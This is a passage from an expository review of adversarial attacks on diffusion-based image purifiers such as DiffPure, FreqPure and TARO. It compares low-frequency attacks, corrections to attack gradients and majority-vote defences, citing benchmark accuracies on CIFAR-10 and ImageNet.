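In the cosine transform of an image, this random noise has the same average strength in every wave, about 43. Suppose an attacker changes each pixel of a 32×32 image by 8 levels, up or down, in a pattern that resembles noise. This perturbation has a strength of about 8 in every wave, well below that of the added noise. A uniform shift of 8 levels puts all its strength into the constant component, where it reaches 8 × 32 = 256, about six times the noise.

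Denoising then removes fine patterns even when they are strong. A simple denoiser that knows only how strong each wave usually is in photographs would multiply it by

S² / (S² + σ²)

where S is the usual strength and σ is the strength of the noise. If a slow wave typically has a strength of 1,000, the denoiser keeps 99.8% of it. If a fast one typically has a strength of 5, the denoiser keeps 1.3%. It treats a checkerboard as noise and soft shading as part of the picture.

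A real diffusion model also uses the shapes in the image, so it might detect a tint that continues unnaturally across an object's outline. But it is unlikely to remove a smooth perturbation that could plausibly belong to a photograph.

Adding more noise hides more of the perturbation, but also more of the photograph. Pei, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain*, describe this with a signal-to-noise ratio for each wave:

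SNR = √α · |X| / ( √(1 − α) · |E| )

X and E are the strengths of that wave in the image and in the noise. As t* rises, the ratio falls for every wave. Photographs have most of their energy in slow waves, so they lose fine detail before broad shapes. The table shows how this affected DiffPure on ImageNet under a PGD attack with a budget of 4/255. The accuracies come from Pei and colleagues, and the noise levels assume the standard schedule.

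| t* | Noise (grey levels) | Correct on clean images (%) | Correct under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 92 | 74.0 | 40.6 |
| 0.3 | 157 | 72.9 | 48.2 |
| 0.4 | 259 | 61.7 | 41.7 |

At t* = 0.4, the noise is larger than the difference between black and white, and errors in reconstructing the image reduce accuracy more than masking the perturbation improves it.

### Attackers who ignored the purifier

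In *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models*, Amerehi and Healy (2025) tested whether DiffPure also defends against perturbations other than pixel noise. A Fourier transform describes each wave in an image by its amplitude, or strength, and its phase, or the position of its crests. Their attacks altered amplitudes, phases, pixels, or combinations of these, while keeping the ℓ2 distance from the original image small. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet in per cent, averaged over five such attacks.

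| Classifier | Clean | Attacked | Clean, purified | Attacked, purified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 7.5 | 70.1 | 65.6 |
| ViT-B | 80.5 | 0.9 | 76.0 | 74.7 |
| Swin-B | 84.6 | 0.0 | 78.8 | 77.3 |

In the examples that Amerehi and Healy show, perturbations against ResNet-50 were mostly high-frequency, while those against ViT-B, a vision transformer, and Swin-B, which has a related design, were in the middle and low frequencies. After purification, accuracy on attacked images was 1.2 points lower than on clean ones for ViT-B and 1.5 points lower for Swin-B, compared with 4.5 points for ResNet-50. If low frequencies helped a perturbation survive purification, the gaps for ViT-B and Swin-B should have been the larger ones. However, the three classifiers may differ in how well they tolerate leftover traces, and the attacks did not use perturbations of equal size.

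These attacks were apparently designed without taking the purifier into account. The attacker's objective includes the distance from the original image and the classifier's loss on the attacked image, but not purification. Amerehi and Healy mention a method for computing gradients through the purifier, which leaves some ambiguity. But the attacks nearly always fooled the classifiers without the purifier and almost never survived purification, which is the usual pattern when an attacker ignores a defence.

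Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, found the same pattern with PGD. When they computed the attack without accounting for the purifier, it fooled an undefended ResNet-50 every time, but succeeded only 6.0% of the time behind DiffPure. The system with DiffPure made errors on 4.8% of unattacked images, so the attack had almost no effect.

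### Purifiers that copy the low frequencies back

Pei and colleagues compared attacked images with their originals and found that the damage to both amplitude and phase tended to grow with frequency. They concluded that DiffPure destroys low-frequency content unnecessarily. Their purifier, FreqPure, restores some of this content by adjusting the diffusion model's current estimate of the clean image at every denoising step.

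- It replaces the amplitudes of the slow waves with those of the image it received.
- It moves the phases of the slow waves to within a set range of those in the received image.

On CIFAR-10, FreqPure classified 77.4% of images correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, compared with 63.6% for DiffPure. The gap was smaller under PGD with 200 steps, where FreqPure scored 59.4% and DiffPure 56.8%. On ImageNet under PGD, FreqPure scored 59.8%, compared with 48.2% for DiffPure at its best setting. Either of FreqPure's two changes alone gave most of the gain over a version with neither. On CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, that version scored 71.7%, compared with 77.4% with only the amplitude change and 76.2% with only the phase change.

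This design could be a serious mistake against a smooth attack. Suppose a slow wave has an amplitude of 1,000 in the original photograph and the attacker raises it to 1,100. The diffusion model might move it part of the way back, but FreqPure resets it to 1,100 at every step. Pei and colleagues allow the phases to vary within a range because, they say, copying them directly would preserve the perturbation. They copy the amplitudes directly because the attacks they measured had hardly changed them.

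That assumption depends on the attack. Maiya and colleagues had found that ordinary ImageNet networks were most sensitive to low and middle frequencies, so an attacker who knows about FreqPure would have good reason to concentrate the perturbation in those frequencies. Pei and colleagues' main tests used attacks limited by the ℓ∞ or ℓ2 norm, with no term for smoothness. These attacks did target the purifier, but they used approximate gradients, and the team acknowledges that computing accurate ones quickly remains difficult.

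### Getting the gradients right

To include DiffPure in the attack, an attacker has to differentiate through 100 or more runs of a large network, and storing every intermediate calculation would take far too much memory. BPDA avoids this by computing gradients as if the purifier did nothing, but DiffPure changes an image much more than an ordinary filter does. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a BPDA attack transferred to a 5×5 averaging filter 77.6% of the time and to DiffPure 15.8% of the time.

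An attacker can compute the exact gradient with less memory by storing only the image at each step, then rerunning the steps one at a time on the way back to recover the network's intermediate values. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) found several errors in how earlier programs did this. One came from rounding, which made the time values on the way back differ slightly from those on the way forward, so the network reran each step at slightly the wrong time. In an example on CIFAR-10, the resulting error grew as large as the correct gradient over 100 steps.

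Another error affected tests of guided purifiers, which use the received image at every step to keep the purified image close to it. Earlier attackers had ignored the gradient that flows through this guidance. The omission was most serious for MimicDiffusion, which starts from pure noise and uses the received image only as a guide. Its inventors reported about 92% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Kassis and colleagues included the guidance gradient and reduced this to between 26% and 28%, even though the defence combined 128 purified versions of each image.

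They also objected to how researchers had counted successes. DiffPure is random, so the same attacked image can be classified correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Most researchers had purified the finished image only once. If an image has a 10% chance of being misclassified after each purification, the defence will usually pass that test, but an attacker who can submit the image ten times has a 65% chance of at least one success.

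The table shows DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent, for ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255. WideResNet-28-10 and WideResNet-70-16 are two sizes of the same classifier.

| When the attack counts as a success | Classifier | Earlier exact gradients | Corrected gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| The finished image, purified once, is wrong | WideResNet-28-10 | 62.1 | 48.1 |
| Any of 20 purified versions of the finished image is wrong | WideResNet-28-10 | 56.3 | 30.9 |
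| Any of 10 purified versions is wrong at any step of the attack | WideResNet-70-16 | 36.9 | 17.2 |

DiffPure originally scored 70.6% on the first of these tests, under a cruder approximation of the gradients. Correcting the gradients mattered less there than it appears from the table, because two attacks using other methods had already lowered the score to 46.9% and 48.3%. However, Kassis and colleagues used only ten steps, while earlier attackers often used up to 100.

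They also prove a theorem, which they present as refuting the idea that purification returns an image to the set of natural images. The attacker's objective is an average over the possible purified images, weighted by their probability. Changing the input changes only those probabilities, not the classifier's answer for any particular purified image, so a successful attack must make the diffusion model more likely to produce images that the classifier gets wrong. This usefully describes how an attack works, but it is true of any random preprocessing step, and the theorem doesn't establish how large a perturbation the attacker needs, so the case against DiffPure rests on the experiments.

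### Voting over purified copies

Kassis and colleagues proposed improving the defence by purifying several copies of the image with different random noise, classifying each one, and returning the most common answer.

Suppose each of 11 copies independently has a 30% chance of being wrong. At least one will be wrong 98% of the time, but a majority will be wrong only 8% of the time. To beat the majority vote reliably, an attacker has to make each copy more likely to be wrong than right.

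The next table gives DiffPure's robust accuracy (%) with WideResNet-70-16 under the same ℓ∞ attack. The attacker averaged gradients over 128 copies in the last row and 10 in the others.

| Copies | Attack succeeds if any copy is wrong | Attack succeeds if the vote is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.2 | 35.2 |
| 10 | 17.2 | 39.5 |
| 128 | 17.6 | 47.7 |

Voting with more copies helped even though the attacker also had better gradients. Accuracy on clean images rose from 89.1% with one copy to 92.2% with 128. On one high-end graphics processor, one copy took 5.3 seconds, ten took 6.5 seconds and 128 took 26.5 seconds.

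### A low-frequency attack on the vote

Kassis and colleagues suggest that voting works because ordinary attacks make large changes to individual pixels, and DiffPure's noise dilutes these changes in most of the random copies. They expected low-frequency changes to survive in more of the copies. To produce such changes, they adapted UnMarker, a method two of them had developed for removing watermarks from images.

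The attack uses filters that replace each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. The attacker learns separate weights for each pixel, whereas an ordinary blur uses the same weights throughout the image. If three neighbouring pixels have values of 96, 100 and 104, averaging the last two changes the middle pixel to 102, while averaging the first two changes it to 98. The attacker can therefore brighten one pixel and darken another.

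Filters alone cannot change a flat area, because an average of equal values is the same value. The attacker therefore also adds an ordinary perturbation δ before filtering. If δ raises one pixel of a flat area by 9 levels, and all nine pixels in the 3×3 square around it take equal averages, each of them rises by 1. The attacker chooses δ and the weights by minimising

ℓ(F(x + δ), y) + c · max( LPIPS(x, F(x + δ)) − 0.05, 0 )

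F is a chain of several filters, and ℓ measures how far the correct class y leads after purification, averaged over many random copies. The second term is zero while the LPIPS distance from the original is at most 0.05, and the large constant c penalises any excess heavily. The attack discards images that end up over this limit, but it does not restrict how much any one pixel may change.

The table gives percentage robust accuracy under voting. GDMP is a guided purifier, and DeiT-S is a vision transformer. The norm-bounded attack had an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

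| Purifier | Dataset and classifier | Copies | Norm-bounded attack | Low-frequency attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 128 | 47.7 | 3.1 |
| DiffPure | ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2 | 8 | 29.7 | 0.0 |
| DiffPure | ImageNet, DeiT-S | 8 | 32.8 | 0.0 |
| GDMP | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 128 | 32.8 | 0.4 |
| GDMP | ImageNet, DeiT-S | 8 | 32.8 | 0.4 |

In their main CIFAR-10 results, Kassis and colleagues report that DiffPure's accuracy was 39.45% under the norm-bounded attack and 3.13% under the low-frequency one. The first figure comes from a vote of only ten copies, so 47.7% is the fairer comparison, and it widens the gap. Each test used 256 images, so DiffPure got about eight right under the low-frequency attack on CIFAR-10 and none on ImageNet. Replacing the smaller WideResNet-28-10 with an adversarially trained version did not help, as accuracy was then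 0.8%.

So DiffPure in this form does not protect against an attacker who knows about it and can make large enough changes. It is less clear whether the changes need to be smooth.

### Smoothness or a larger budget

The two attacks in the table had different limits. The unfiltered attack could change each pixel by at most 4 or 8 levels, while the low-frequency attack could change pixels by any amount if LPIPS stayed low. Kassis and colleagues list larger perturbations as one advantage of working at low frequencies. They did not run the low-frequency attack with an ℓ∞ limit, or an unfiltered attack with the same LPIPS limit. Either would have helped to separate the effect of low frequencies from the effect of larger perturbations.

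Their result for the warping attack stAdv suggests that the looser limit matters. This attack also has no pixel limit, and it too defeated the voting defence on both datasets, although its perturbations can be quite rough. On ImageNet, it needed warps severe enough to ruin the pictures and stopped working with gentler settings.

The filters also don't guarantee a smooth perturbation. Each filter starts with all its weight on its own pixel, and a filter that stayed that way would pass δ through unchanged. The filters give less weight to neighbours of a different colour, so the perturbation can change abruptly at the edges of objects. In this respect the attack is closer to the image-guided attack of Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues than to SmoothFool. Kassis and colleagues show sample images but don't report the perturbations' total variation or frequencies.

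The claim that the attack is imperceptible is based on sample images and the LPIPS limit, which earlier work had used as a threshold. The claim was not tested with human viewers, and a low LPIPS score is weaker evidence when the attack optimises that score directly.

Wang and colleagues came closer to comparing attacks at equal visibility. Using ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-50, they computed attacks through a simplified diffusion purifier with three denoising steps and transferred them to other purifiers. They measured an LPIPS distance of 0.0258 for a PGD attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, and set that distance as the limit for DiffBreak. The table shows each attack's success rate in per cent.

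| Defence attacked | PGD through the purifier | DiffBreak, same LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.6 | 49.6 |
| 5×5 averaging filter | 94.2 | 68.8 |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 82.2 | 63.6 |
| DiffPure | 63.6 | 53.0 |
| MimicDiffusion | 80.8 | 50.8 |

PGD did better than DiffBreak against every defence, which is evidence against the idea that coherence alone gets perturbations through a purifier. However, DiffBreak's success rate varied less. It was slightly higher with DiffPure than with no defence, while PGD's fell by 24 points. Perhaps DiffBreak's perturbations survive purification well but are too weak to change the answer as often as PGD's.

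This comparison has two limitations. First, the attacker had no access to the defence, unlike in the setting Kassis and colleagues studied. Second, Wang and colleagues' list of differences between the attacks mentions DiffBreak's LPIPS limit but not its per-pixel filters. They ran all the attacks with a common PGD procedure, so their version of DiffBreak may not have been especially low-frequency.

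In another experiment, more directly relevant to smoothness, they computed PGD perturbations through the 5×5 averaging filter, so the perturbations had to contain slow variations that the filter lets through. These fooled the filtered classifier 100% of the time, the undefended one 51.4% of the time, and the one defended by DiffPure only 7.4% of the time. Replacing the averaging filter with a blur and added noise gave 7.8% against DiffPure. A perturbation that survives a blur therefore does not necessarily survive DiffPure, at least at 4/255. Success against DiffPure rose to 63.6% when they computed the perturbations through the simplified diffusion purifier instead, so including the right kind of defence in the calculation mattered far more than getting through a filter.

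### Purifiers that search for a clean image

Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, report much better results against the low-frequency attack with purifiers that repeatedly adjust the received image until the diffusion model rates it as a likely photograph. DiffPure instead adds noise once and then removes it.

Their earlier method, AAOpt, also uses a second model, trained on adversarial perturbations. It minimises

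−log p(x) − λ · log p_pert(x − x_adv)

where x_adv is the received image and x is the current guess at the clean one. The first term is small if x looks like a photograph. The second is small if the difference between the two images looks like a typical adversarial perturbation, and λ sets how much this counts.

TARO changes the first term by denoising the current guess at two or more noise levels. High noise gives a coarse estimate u_c, which keeps the broad structure and loses detail. Low noise gives a fine estimate u_f, which keeps the detail but may also keep some of the perturbation. With two levels, TARO moves the image towards

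u_c + γ(u_f − u_c)

If the coarse estimate of a pixel is 100, the fine one is 104 and γ is 1.5, the target is 106. A γ above 1 therefore exaggerates the detail that the coarse estimate lacks.

The table shows accuracy under the low-frequency attack on CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-28-10, in per cent. DiffPure-EDM is DiffPure with a newer diffusion model. TARO-2-AA combines TARO's two noise levels with AAOpt's model of perturbations. The last column shows accuracy when the attacker computes perturbations against DiffPure-EDM and then tries them on the other defences.

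| Defence | Direct attack | Transferred attack |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure-EDM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AAOpt | 85.4 ± 4.4 | 93.2 ± 2.9 |
| TARO-2-AA | 90.1 ± 1.5 | 94.7 ± 1.4 |

Wesego and Rooshenas used only 64 images, averaged over three trials, because the attack required so much computation. The gap between AAOpt and TARO-2-AA under direct attack is about three images in 64, so it is hard to say which is better. The gap between either of them and DiffPure is far too large to be due to sampling error.

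The bigger question is whether the attacker had correct gradients. These purifiers run their own optimisation, and an attacker has to differentiate through all of it. The two versions of CLIPure, another such purifier, had reported robust accuracies of 91.1% and 88.0%, but a default software setting had cut the gradient inside the purifier's loop. When Wesego and Rooshenas restored the gradient, both accuracies fell to 0%.

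In their main PGD tests, Wesego and Rooshenas approximated the gradient through the purifier with a single step. In a separate test on 128 images, they ran AutoAttack with gradients through the whole process. They report using 100 attack steps and 20 random copies for averaging in the low-frequency test, but don't say which of these gradients the attacker used, so the 85% and 90% figures are provisional.

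The AutoAttack test gives some reason to believe them. With full gradients and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, TARO-2-AA kept 87.5% accuracy and AAOpt 85.5%, about the same as under PGD with the one-step approximation. Plain TARO, which lacks the model of perturbations, fell from 88.3% under PGD to 71.1% under AutoAttack. The low-frequency tests do not include plain TARO.

The transfer result does not depend on gradients through AAOpt or TARO. The perturbations defeated DiffPure-EDM on every image, yet more than 90% of the images were classified correctly after purification with either AAOpt or TARO. Any smoothness in the perturbations was not enough to get them past purifiers of a different design. This seems at odds with Wang and colleagues' finding that attacks transfer readily between purifiers, but they used larger images and did not test AAOpt or TARO, and most of their diffusion purifiers were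 related to DiffPure.

Plain TARO's accuracy was 88.3% under PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 but 69.2% with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The ℓ2 attack was weaker when measured by ℓ2 norm, since changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a norm of about 1.7. Wesego and Rooshenas attribute the drop to ℓ2 perturbations being smoother or more spread out, but they don't report measuring this. Penalising disagreement between the estimates at different noise levels raised accuracy under the ℓ2 attack to 89.0%, so the weakness was not inherent in the approach. DiffPure showed the reverse pattern in the same comparison, with 51.3% under ℓ∞ attacks and 82.1% under ℓ2 ones.

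### What a purifier gives back

Wang and colleagues found that purification rarely recovers the right answer by restoring the original photograph, rather than by producing a different one that the classifier still labels correctly. They made five noisy versions of an image by adding random noise of plus or minus 16 levels, purified each one, and compared the results with the purified clean image. They averaged each result over ten runs to reduce the purifier's own randomness.

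A pixel counted as purified if its value stayed within 2 levels of the comparison in all five trials. It counted as smoothed if it moved by more than 2 levels in the same direction every time, even though the noise had pushed it up in some trials and down in others. Smoothed pixels were common in the resulting maps, and purified pixels were less common. Wang and colleagues conclude that purifiers mostly suppress or redirect a perturbation rather than reverse it.

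However, they inferred this from random noise, not from attacks. Random noise contains little slow variation, so the experiment can't show what happens to a smooth perturbation. The comparison image had also gone through the purifier, which alters even clean photographs.

Pei and colleagues provide some evidence from actual attacks. They compared purified images with the originals using the internal features of DINO, an image-recognition network. A score of 1 means the features are identical. DiffPure scored 0.887 on clean images and 0.820 on attacked ones. FreqPure came closer to the originals, with 0.917 and 0.877, but still did not fully restore them. Good accuracy after purification therefore does not prove that the perturbation is gone.
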